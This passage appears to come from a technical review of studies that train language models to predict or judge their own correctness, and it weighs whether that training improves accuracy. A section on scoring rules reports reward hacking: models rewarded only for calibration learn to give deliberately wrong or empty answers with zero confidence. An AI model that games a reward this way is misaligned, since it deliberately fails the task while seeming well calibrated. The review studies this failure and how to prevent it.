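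The saving from gating comes from a program acting on the forecast, so gating isn't transfer either. The evidence for transfer comes from plain MAPR, which trains on every problem and uses the forecasts only to reward the model for making them.

### The search for a replication

No independent group appears to have repeated the MAPR experiments yet. The nearest studies differ from it in ways that matter.

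The closest of these studies, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), trained ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters solely to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation between forecast and accuracy on new topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of this increase may come from a difference in measurement, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' forecasts from their internal activity.

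The training added a small set of new weights to each model, and with those weights in place the model could no longer answer questions. Forecasting skill can evidently grow while the ability to answer disappears. This doesn't contradict MAPR, in which the model keeps practising solutions throughout, and Yax and colleagues weren't trying to improve the answers. But it does mean that learning to forecast doesn't automatically improve answers, even though both abilities use the same network. If MAPR's gains are real, they depend on training forecasting and solving together.

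*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It trains models to say whether they know an answer and also measures their accuracy. On Qwen2.5 3B, an older and smaller relative of the models in the MAPR experiments, its method, ESMA, beat both PPO and GRPO on discrimination and accuracy. The skill also carried over to a prompt that let the model reply that it didn't know. Agreement between the two formats rose from 59.9% to 78.1% with ESMA and to 65.1% with GRPO. So the same model can have both the best self-knowledge and the highest accuracy. But because the paper compares training algorithms, it can't separate the effect of learning to predict from the effect of a better algorithm.

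## Training a model to judge its answers after solving

A model that learns to spot mistakes in its finished solutions might also avoid those mistakes, or catch them sooner, when solving new problems. Four studies trained models to judge finished answers and then measured how well they solved new problems. All four report higher accuracy for at least some models, but where the effect of judging can be isolated, the gain is usually no more than about three points. Some of the clearest evidence comes from models that learned to judge other models' answers.

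### An evaluation written only in training

*Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PCL, a method from the technology company ByteDance that trains models to keep writing after they have answered. After the answer, where an ordinary training example ends, a PCL example adds a special marker, a written evaluation of the answer, and the scores the model expects the answer to earn. In use, the program stops the model at the marker, so the model never writes the evaluation. Any improvement in its answers must therefore come from training.

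Each training batch combines three kinds of practice. The model imitates worked solutions from the dataset, which is known as supervised fine-tuning. It also imitates evaluations that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote about solutions of its own. Fei and colleagues kept only the evaluations that scored the answer correctly, including those that recognised a wrong answer as wrong. Finally, the model practises with GRPO, writing eight complete outputs for each question. Each output earns the sum of an accuracy reward $R_a$ (1 for a correct answer), a format reward $R_f$ (1 if all the parts are present) and a consistency reward for accurate self-assessment:

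$$R_c = 1 - \lVert R_{\text{pred}} - R_{\text{true}} \rVert_1 .$$

Here $R_{\text{pred}}$ contains the accuracy and format scores that the model predicted, and $R_{\text{true}}$ contains the actual ones. When the format is complete and the model predicts that it is, a correct answer earns 3 in total if the model predicts it is correct and 2 if it predicts it is wrong. A wrong answer earns 2 if the model predicts it is wrong and 1 if it predicts it is correct.

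PCL applies this total to the whole output, including the solution, so a failed solution earns a higher reward if the model admits the failure. If anything, that should hold accuracy back. MAPR, the forecasting method, rewards forecasts and solutions separately. PCL's consistency reward also adds no training signal when the model always predicts success. In that case $R_c = R_a$ for every answer, which doubles the reward gap between correct and wrong answers, but GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation.

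### How much the consistency reward adds

Fei and colleagues tested PCL most thoroughly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with about 1,300 test questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 75.2 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO together | 76.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 64.9 |
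| The same, plus evaluation text | 78.0 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 65.9 |
| Full PCL without the consistency reward | 77.4 | 56.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| Full PCL without GPT-4.1's evaluations | 78.2 | 56.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Full PCL | 78.9 | 58.3 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

Full PCL beats fine-tuning followed by GRPO by about 3.5 points, but not all of that gain comes from self-assessment. Running fine-tuning and GRPO together instead of in sequence adds 0.4 points. Having the model write an evaluation, without rewarding accurate evaluations, adds another 1.1.

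Removing the consistency reward from the full method lowers the average by 1.9 points, or between 20 and 27 questions per model. For models that never saw GPT-4.1's evaluations, the consistency reward raises the average by 1.1 points, from 65.9% to 67.0%, though the 7B model gains only 0.2. Rewarding accurate self-assessment therefore seems to add between one and two points on average. It helped all three models in both comparisons, but Fei and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

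Imitating GPT-4.1's evaluations helps more without reinforcement learning. On its own, it raises the fine-tuned models from 60.1% to 63.4%, although the 7B model gains almost nothing. The evaluations can include recalculated steps, so the smaller models may have learned some arithmetic from GPT-4.1 as well as how to judge answers.

The absolute scores are another reason for caution. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *VeriThinker*, measured the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B at 91.8% on GSM8K before any further training, while the best PCL model of that size scores 78.9%. Fei and colleagues warn that their marking is unusually strict, because it counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one in the expected place. Some of PCL's gain could therefore come from tidier formatting. That would fit the training, since the model practises predicting its format score as well as its accuracy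 score.

It is also unclear how good the models became at judging themselves. The consistency reward stayed near 0.9 for most of training, while the accuracy reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. By the end, a model that called every answer correct would have earned about the same consistency reward. The test results cover only accuracy, so they can't show whether the models that improved most at judging also improved most at solving.

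### Results on other kinds of question

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, PCL averaged 75.1%, against 70.6% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO. All three models gained between 4.4 and 4.8 points. The test portion has only about 230 questions, so each gain amounts to ten or eleven questions. Fei and colleagues didn't test PCL without the consistency reward in this experiment, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from that reward.

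On MathQA, a larger set of mathematics questions, the 7B Qwen model gained 3.2 points over fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The 1.5B Qwen model lost 0.04 points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.24. Fei and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to benefit on harder material. But the Llama model is the largest of the three, and on GSM8K a 3B model gained the most over the same baseline. Capacity could still matter if it means skill at the task, because Llama scored well below the 7B Qwen model on MathQA. The researchers also suggest that the cause may be the format reward, which fluctuated widely early in the smaller models' training, but this has more to do with learning the output format than with self-assessment.

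### The theoretical argument for PCL

Fei and colleagues also present a mathematical argument that PCL should work. Let $x$ be a question, $y$ its target solution, $e$ the evaluation, $r$ the predicted reward and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $y^+$ is the solution with $e$ and $r$ appended, the chain rule gives

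$$I(\theta; y^+ \mid x) = I(\theta; y \mid x) + I(\theta; e, r \mid x, y).$$

They take the last term to be positive and conclude that the model can learn more from the extended text.

However, having more information in the labels does not necessarily lead to better answers. Suppose each worked solution came with the date it was written. The date would also add information, since the question and solution don't determine it, but learning dates would not improve the model's arithmetic. Only an experiment can show that the added information is useful for solving problems.

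It is also misleading to call the verdict new information. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so once both are given, the correct verdict adds zero mutual information. The verdict may still help a model that could work it out in principle but not in practice, but mutual information doesn't account for that difficulty.

The proof of a separate convergence theorem assumes that the marker after the answer divides the model's parameters into two nearly separate sets, one that solution training mainly changes and one that evaluation training mainly changes. This would keep the two kinds of training from interfering with each other, but also from helping each other, because learning to evaluate would hardly change the parameters that produce solutions. The assumption would therefore undermine the case for transfer, but it is doubtful because a language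 model uses the same weights to write the text before and after the marker.

### Rewarding nothing but the verdict

In PCL, the model practises solving and judging at the same time. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to judge whether their own answers were correct, with no reward for solving, and then tested them on solving.

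At each step, the model attempts 128 mathematics problems eight times each, and a program marks the 1,024 answers. The researchers then choose 128 of these answers for the model to judge. They discard outputs that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer, and drop every problem on which all eight attempts failed, since it is probably too hard for the model. They spread their choices over many problems so that a few don't dominate, and take equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The model writes eight verdicts on each chosen answer, and GRPO rewards the verdicts that match the program's marks.

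Balancing the examples prevents the model from earning a high reward by giving every answer the same verdict. Without balancing, a weak model, which gets most problems wrong, could reject everything, and a strong model could accept everything. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, saw this happen when they trained a model to judge whether its own text was safe. With unbalanced examples, the model came to call nearly everything safe, flagging fewer than 10% of items in a test set where half were unsafe. With balanced examples, its verdicts were about 86% accurate.

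Chen and colleagues compared models given 1,000 steps of verdict training with models given 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO on solving. All were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which matters because Qwen models sometimes improve under training that does little for other models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, and average solution length in tokens. The "alternating" models switched between the two kinds of training.

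| Model | Accuracy, solving | Accuracy, verdicts | Accuracy, alternating | Tokens, solving | Tokens, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, verdict training did about as well as training on solving, which is surprising because models trained on verdicts were never rewarded for a solution. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. On AIME25, a 30-question competition paper, the 7B model scored 11.7% after verdict training and 18.1% after training on solving, a difference of about two questions. The verdict-trained model was also 5.6 points behind on AMC23, another competition set. It offset these losses with higher scores on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) and two other benchmarks.

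At each step, a model in verdict training writes 1,024 solutions and then 1,024 verdicts, while a model in ordinary training writes only the solutions. The verdict models also trained on a set of problems that excluded the hopelessly hard ones.

Judging and solving may not have been different tasks here. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the verification prompt contains the problem and the model's final prediction, but not the reasoning that led to it. If the model sees only "the answer is 42", the obvious way to check it is to solve the problem again and compare. Rewarding a correct verdict would then indirectly reward solving the problem correctly. This would explain why the models got better at solving, but the improvement would have little to do with self-assessment.

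### Comparison with the untrained models

The main results compare one kind of training with another but omit the models' scores before training. A tie between verdict training and solving practice could therefore mean that both worked well or that neither helped much.

Chen and colleagues do report some scores for the 1.5B model before training in a separate experiment on voting, where the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts as its final answer.

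| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |

By this measure, a thousand steps of solving practice raised the average over the four benchmarks by only 0.3 points, from 23.1% to 23.4%, while verdict training raised it by about two points. This supports the claim that verdict training improves the 1.5B model's answers, but solving practice was a weak method to compare it with. Voting may understate what solving practice achieved, because a model can become more reliable on single attempts without changing its most common answer.

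*VeriThinker* reports the closest available figure for the untrained 7B model, 78.6% on MATH500. That is higher than the 2026 study's scores of 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on verdicts. Both studies used the same settings for randomness, but differences in prompts and marking could account for several points. Even so, both kinds of training may have made the 7B model worse at MATH500, with verdict training harming it less.

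The solution lengths also suggest that verdict training barely changed how the 7B model solves problems. Chen and colleagues credit this training with making models more efficient, because they learn when a solution needs checking and stop making pointless checks. But on MATH500, the untrained 7B model in *VeriThinker* used only 635 tokens per problem, compared with 783 after training on verdicts and 2,437 after training on solving. Verdict training apparently left the solutions about as long as before, while solving practice made them almost four times as long.

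### Recovering from planted mistakes

Chen and colleagues' test with planted mistakes gives better evidence that the models learned something useful. They took the untrained 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 turn them into unfinished solutions of various lengths, with errors inserted. Each model then had to continue from the flawed beginning and reach the correct answer.

The model trained on verdicts succeeded far more often than either the untrained model or the model trained on solving, which did only slightly better than the untrained one. The test did not require verdicts, so the model was using its training while solving. This is consistent with the idea that learning to judge finished answers also helps a model notice errors as it works.

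There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The model could succeed by ignoring the flawed beginning and starting over, which doesn't require finding the error. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the model's own, because a model that writes a false step may well miss the mistake when it rereads the step. Tan and colleagues observed that a model judging its own answer could solve the problem again in the same way and repeat its mistake.

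### Alternating between solving and judging

Besides training models on verdicts alone, Chen and colleagues tried combining verdict training with training on solving. In one version, the model trained on verdicts for 400 steps and on solving for 600. In another, it alternated between solving for a number of steps and judging the answers it had just produced. Every model trained for 1,000 steps.

Alternating between solving practice and verdict training gave the best averages for the 1.5B and 7B models, 2.5 and 1.4 points above solving practice alone. For the 3B model the gain was 0.9 points, and verdict training alone did just as well. Training on verdicts for the first 400 steps helped the two smaller models, but the 7B model scored 38.7%, slightly below the 38.9% it reached with solving practice alone.

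The alternating version is closer to the test of transfer described at the start, because the model keeps practising solutions and spends part of its training on judging. It also did better than rewarding both tasks within the same step, which produced averages of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. At 7B, mixing the rewards scored 1.7 points lower than solving practice alone. PCL also combines its rewards within a step, so an alternating version of PCL might do better.

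But here too, scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others. The alternating 3B model fell from 8.1% to 5.6% on AIME25 and from 50.9% to 47.7% on AMC23, but gained almost five points on MATH500. Because the results come from single training runs and the changes vary this much between benchmarks, an average gain of one or two points is at best weak evidence of improvement.

### Whether practice at solving improves judgment

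Chen and colleagues argue that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve judging. They tested this by having each model judge solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
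| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is clear in the 1.5B model, where solving practice added 0.4 points and verdict training added almost 17. In the 3B model, solving practice made the verdicts worse. But in the 7B model, solving practice added 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from verdict training, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models. The study did not test models larger than 7B, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these might behave differently.

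These verdicts were also on a different model's solutions, so they aren't self-assessments. Chen and colleagues did track verdicts on a model's own answers during training, and the 1.5B model showed the same asymmetry. But the improvement on another model's solutions suggests that some of what the models learned was general skill at checking mathematics.

### Verdicts on other models' answers

*VeriThinker* goes further and uses no self-assessment. Chen, Ma and colleagues wanted to stop reasoning models from repeatedly checking correct work. They had five small Qwen models solve about 300,000 mathematics problems, marked the answers automatically, and selected roughly 340,000 solutions, some correct and some wrong. They then fine-tuned three reasoning models to respond to each solution with one of two fixed sentences, stating either that every step was correct or that there might be mistakes.

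This design avoids the re-solving problem. The models see the full solution and reply with a stock sentence, so the training neither gives them practice at writing out solutions nor teaches them to imitate the ones they read. Their own solutions still changed after this training.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 | 64.0 | −30% |
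| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2 | 74.3 | −34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 55.5 | −24% |

The accuracies are averages over MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition. None of these averages fell after this kind of training, but a few individual results did, such as the Llama model's accuracy on MATH500, which dropped from 90.6% to 89.9%. The later study by Chen and colleagues describes this kind of training as sometimes slightly reducing performance, which is true only of those individual results. Conventional fine-tuning on shortened solutions reduced accuracy by 4.8 to 8.7 points.

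Chen, Ma and colleagues varied the labels to find out what the models were learning. Swapping them, so that the model approved wrong solutions and rejected correct ones, shortened its own solutions just as well. Replacing the two sentences with the words "North" and "South" also shortened them, but assigning the labels at random did not. The effect evidently depends on learning to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, not on learning to express approval or doubt, and practising short replies isn't enough to produce it.

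The researchers also tested whether the models had become better at deciding when to look for mistakes. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking something. The researchers took 50 correct solutions by the 7B model, cut each one off just before its first "Wait", and measured how likely the model was to write that word next. Verdict training made this much less likely. When they planted an error, such as changing $3 \times 7 = 21$ to $3 \times 7 = 27$, the verdict-trained model was about one percentage point more likely to write "Wait" than the original model. The model fine-tuned on short solutions had become less likely to write it with or without an error. So verdict training made checking more selective, mostly by removing unnecessary checks.

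The more relevant results for transfer come from three models that don't write long reasoning and so had few unnecessary checks to remove. After verdict training, their accuracy on MATH500 rose from 78.6% to 80.2% for the general 7B model, from 85.0% to 87.6% for a 7B model specialised in mathematics, and from 77.0% to 80.2% for a 1.5B model. On GSM8K they gained between 0.5 and 1.1 points. Unlike the 2026 study, *VeriThinker* reports the starting scores, so these are improvements over the untrained models. But it doesn't compare verdict training with an equal amount of practice at solving, so it can't show whether judging is a better use of training time.

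Yax and colleagues found that models trained only to forecast could no longer answer questions while the added weights were in place. The VeriThinker models also trained through added weights, and only on verdicts, yet they answered better than before. Training only on judgments therefore doesn't have to destroy the ability to answer. But Chen, Ma and colleagues found that small reasoning models, of about 1.5 billion parameters, tended to lose some of their reasoning ability during the training.

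### Judging alongside a full programme of training

Tan and colleagues at Meta tested post-answer judgments on a larger scale in work first posted in January 2026 and later revised. The model solves a problem, then writes a short critique of its solution, which they call *post-thinking*, and ends with a verdict. The model gets separate rewards for the solution and the verdict, so, unlike in PCL, it can't increase the reward for a failed solution by admitting the failure.

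Their largest gain comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with critiques in three stages. In the first two, it imitated critiques by a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the third, it received a reward for each verdict that matched an automatic check of the answer. Its average single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 4.7 points higher than that of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no critiques.

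| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Training with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| AMC23 | 21.5 | 24.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Tan and colleagues say that this compares two training systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. The model with critiques had an extra stage of general training and two rounds of rewarded mathematics practice, while the other model had one round. After the first round, the model with critiques led by only 1.9 points, and it had already received the extra general training and the larger model's critiques.

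The gain probably didn't come mainly from re-solving the problems. On MATH500, the median critique was 84 tokens, compared with 815 for a solution. On the harder OlympiadBench, solutions were more than twice as long, but critiques didn't grow. Tan and colleagues found that the verdicts were most reliable when the model checked its answer directly, for example by substituting it back into the equation. On science questions, which the training hadn't covered, the verdicts were close to chance at 51.8%.

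A second experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of self-assessment. Tan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with and without a reward for judging its answers. Each judgment was a confidence between 0 and 1, rewarded with 1 minus its Brier score. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. If some were correct and others wrong, it then judged one correct solution four times and one wrong solution four times.

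The judgments improved greatly. Average AUROC over five benchmarks was 0.84 with the confidence reward, compared with 0.61 for the model trained only on solving, which gave its confidence in response to a separate prompt. Average accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.1%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where the score rose by 4.7 points, or about two of the 40 questions. Without AMC23, the average gain is 0.2 points. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 0.8 on OlympiadBench, and rose by 3.0 on the science questions.

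This test is demanding because the model judged its solutions only after finishing them, and both versions practised on the same problems with the same reward for solving them. Confidence training made the model much better at assessing its answers, with almost no improvement in mathematics. Tan and colleagues hypothesise elsewhere that learning to reason about its answers can help a model produce better ones, but for this experiment they emphasise only that the training did not reduce accuracy.

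## When self-assessment improves and accuracy does not

Training can make a model much better at judging its answers without making the answers any better, as Steyvers and colleagues found with GPT-4.1-mini. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's pass rate and the answer's score, which was 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the pass rate was 60%, the target was 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model learned to state these targets and to imitate the reasoning of the correct answers only. On eight mathematics test sets, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80 and its expected calibration error (ECE)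 fell from 0.34 to 0.14. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.5%, despite the training on correct solutions.

Accuracy can also improve while self-assessment gets worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The two abilities can evidently change independently, and a badly chosen reward can even improve one while making the other worse.

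### Why rewarding self-assessment alone favours failure

Suppose the only reward is the negative Brier score, $-(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the model does best by stating $q=p$. Its expected reward is then

$$-\bigl[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\bigr] = -p(1-p).$$

Suppose a model is rewarded only for predicting whether its answer is correct, and the reward is the negative squared error of its stated confidence. Its highest expected reward is $-0.16$ for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct, $-0.25$ at 50%, and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can seldom be sure that it has solved a hard problem, but it can always get a perfect score by writing an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

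The same weakness appears wherever forecasters can influence what they forecast. Someone who holds the only key to a shop and earns a Brier reward for predicting whether it will open tomorrow can get a perfect score by keeping the door locked and forecasting 0. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation when a prediction can affect the outcome. A language model has even more control because it writes the answer it is judging.

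Models learn to exploit this reward. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had reached 63.0% accuracy after RLVR on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They continued training it with only the Brier reward, and its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four datasets tested.

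### Adding a reward for correct answers

Damani and colleagues designed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to remove the incentive to fail. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence. The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = a-(q-a)^2 .$$

When the model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which increases with $p$. The expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

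Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score (log loss), do not work in place of the Brier score. With log loss, the expected reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The table gives the expected reward at honest confidence for each design.

| Chance of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
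| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

According to Tan, Lin and colleagues, when log loss is used, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest attempt with less than a 0.648 chance of success.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At every level of confidence, the penalty for a correct answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the bonus for correctness. The Brier score just meets this condition, because the excess is $(1-q)^2-q^2=1-2q$, which is at most 1, the size of the bonus. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it, and the expected reward becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $0<p<0.5$. For log loss, the excess grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

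*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reaches a similar result for forecasts that determine which action someone takes. Adding a reward for forecasting is safe in this setting if the reward is too small to outweigh the difference in value between the actions.

### When models exploit an unsafe reward

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with high uncertainty to test whether log loss causes a collapse in practice. The model sees up to five draws from five options of unknown probability and must predict the next draw. It can also answer −1, which is never correct, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss answered −1 nearly every time and got nothing right. The model trained with the Brier score was correct 34.4% of the time and well calibrated.

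On HotpotQA, though, the log-loss version did not collapse, reaching 59.5% compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Tan, Lin and colleagues found an intermediate result when they randomly removed two source paragraphs from each HotpotQA question. The table gives their 3B model's accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
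| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The unsafe rewards reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on harder questions, as the theory predicts, because the model's chance of success on them is more often below the threshold. On a mathematics set where training for correctness alone gave accuracies of 39% to 53%, both unsafe rewards brought accuracy to about zero. On the original HotpotQA questions, where training for correctness alone gave 66%, they lowered it by one percentage point or less. Shrinking the log-loss term to about a fifth of its size prevented the drop in accuracy on every dataset.

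A model may also avoid collapse because it rarely states a confidence of 0, so training has few chances to reward it for doing so. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. When they sampled three untrained reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

### RLCR's effect on accuracy

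RLCR still rewards correct answers, but this doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR in four pairs of training runs. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the kind of task it was trained on and on other datasets, along with its ECE on the trained task.

| Model and training data | Trained task, RLVR | Trained task, RLCR | Other tasks, RLVR | Other tasks, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
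|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

On the trained task, RLCR made every model much better calibrated and slightly less accurate. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.9 points, or about nine of the 1,000 HotpotQA test questions, so it could easily be chance.

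The best evidence for transfer is in the first row. The model trained on HotpotQA scored 2.3 points higher with RLCR than with RLVR on six other datasets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. This gain doesn't come from writing an analysis of uncertainty at test time. The RLCR model scored 56.5% without the analysis, and asking the RLVR model for one lowered its score to 52.6%. But the gain did not recur in the other three runs. RLCR was 1.6 and 1.5 points lower in two of them and 0.1 higher in the third, so the average difference over the four runs is close to zero.

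One version of RLCR lost accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This warm-up improved calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned by training on numerical answers and had little to do with self-assessment.

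### The proof that accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues disagree that RLCR improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. They argue that RLVR makes models overconfident, and that using the same updates to correct overconfidence and improve accuracy must make the two goals conflict.

Their evidence that RLVR increases overconfidence depends on how they measure confidence. They use positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during GRPO training when they took confidence from the probabilities of the generated words. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the error fell from 0.426 to 0.363, as one would expect when accuracy rises towards an already high confidence. Discrimination got worse with both measures of confidence.

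The proof that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict concerns a single problem. Let $J$ be the model's average accuracy over its possible outputs and $C$ its average confidence. Training for accuracy makes correct outputs more likely, which also raises $C$ if correct outputs tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In an overconfident model, $C$ is above $J$, so training for calibration has to lower $C$, which opposes the accuracy update.

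In symbols, let $R$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the output, and let $\ell(C,J)$ be the calibration loss. The alignment between the two updates is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi),$$

where a negative value means conflict. The covariance is positive by assumption, and the derivative is positive when the model is overconfident.

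In an underconfident model, the derivative is negative, so the updates agree. Making correct outputs more likely also raises the model's confidence, which was too low. The two goals therefore don't always conflict, though most models meet the condition that Ma and colleagues state, which is overconfidence.

The proof also holds $J$ fixed while working out the calibration update, although their definition of the loss lets $J$ change with the model. This matters a great deal. Take the squared gap, $\ell=(C-J)^2$, and let both quantities change. The alignment becomes

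$$2(C-J)\,J(1-J)\,(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the average confidence on correct outputs minus the average on wrong ones. For an overconfident model this is always positive. The difference $d$ can reach 1 only if the model states 1 on every correct output and 0 on every wrong one, and then it isn't overconfident. So the conflict disappears. A model that claims 90% and succeeds 60% of the time can close the gap by claiming less or by succeeding more. With $d=0.1$, the alignment is about $-0.014$ if accuracy is held fixed and $+0.13$ if it can change. For an underconfident model the sign reverses, and there the goals do conflict. (Both formulas assume that training can adjust the probability of each output separately, which is only roughly true of a real network.)

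RLCR can change accuracy because its reward depends on the answer as well as the confidence. If the model states the same confidence $q$ on every attempt, the Brier term alone gives a correct answer $2q-1$ more reward than a wrong one. At 90% confidence the difference is 0.8, so the calibration reward strengthens the incentive to be correct. The Brier term gives wrong answers more reward only when confidence is below 50%, and even then the bonus for correctness outweighs it, so a correct answer earns $2q$ more in total. The gradient-conflict proof therefore doesn't explain why RLCR would lower accuracy.

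A more plausible cause is the weak incentive on hard problems. If the model reports its true confidence as 5%, a correct answer earns only 0.1 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 in RLVR. GRPO normally rescales the rewards within each group, which restores this signal's size but also magnifies the effect of any differences in confidence between wrong answers.

### Which text receives the confidence reward

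Suppose a model fails a problem four times, stating confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In RLVR all the rewards are 0, so there is no update. In RLCR the rewards are $-0.81$ three times and $-0.01$ once. After GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the last attempt gets an advantage of $+1.73$, as much as a lone correct solution among four would get in RLVR. Since the advantage applies to the whole output, training makes the wrong solution more likely as well as the sensibly low confidence. This only adds noise if confidence is unrelated to how the model reasoned, but if low confidence goes with a particular way of reasoning, such as giving up early, training will encourage that way of reasoning.

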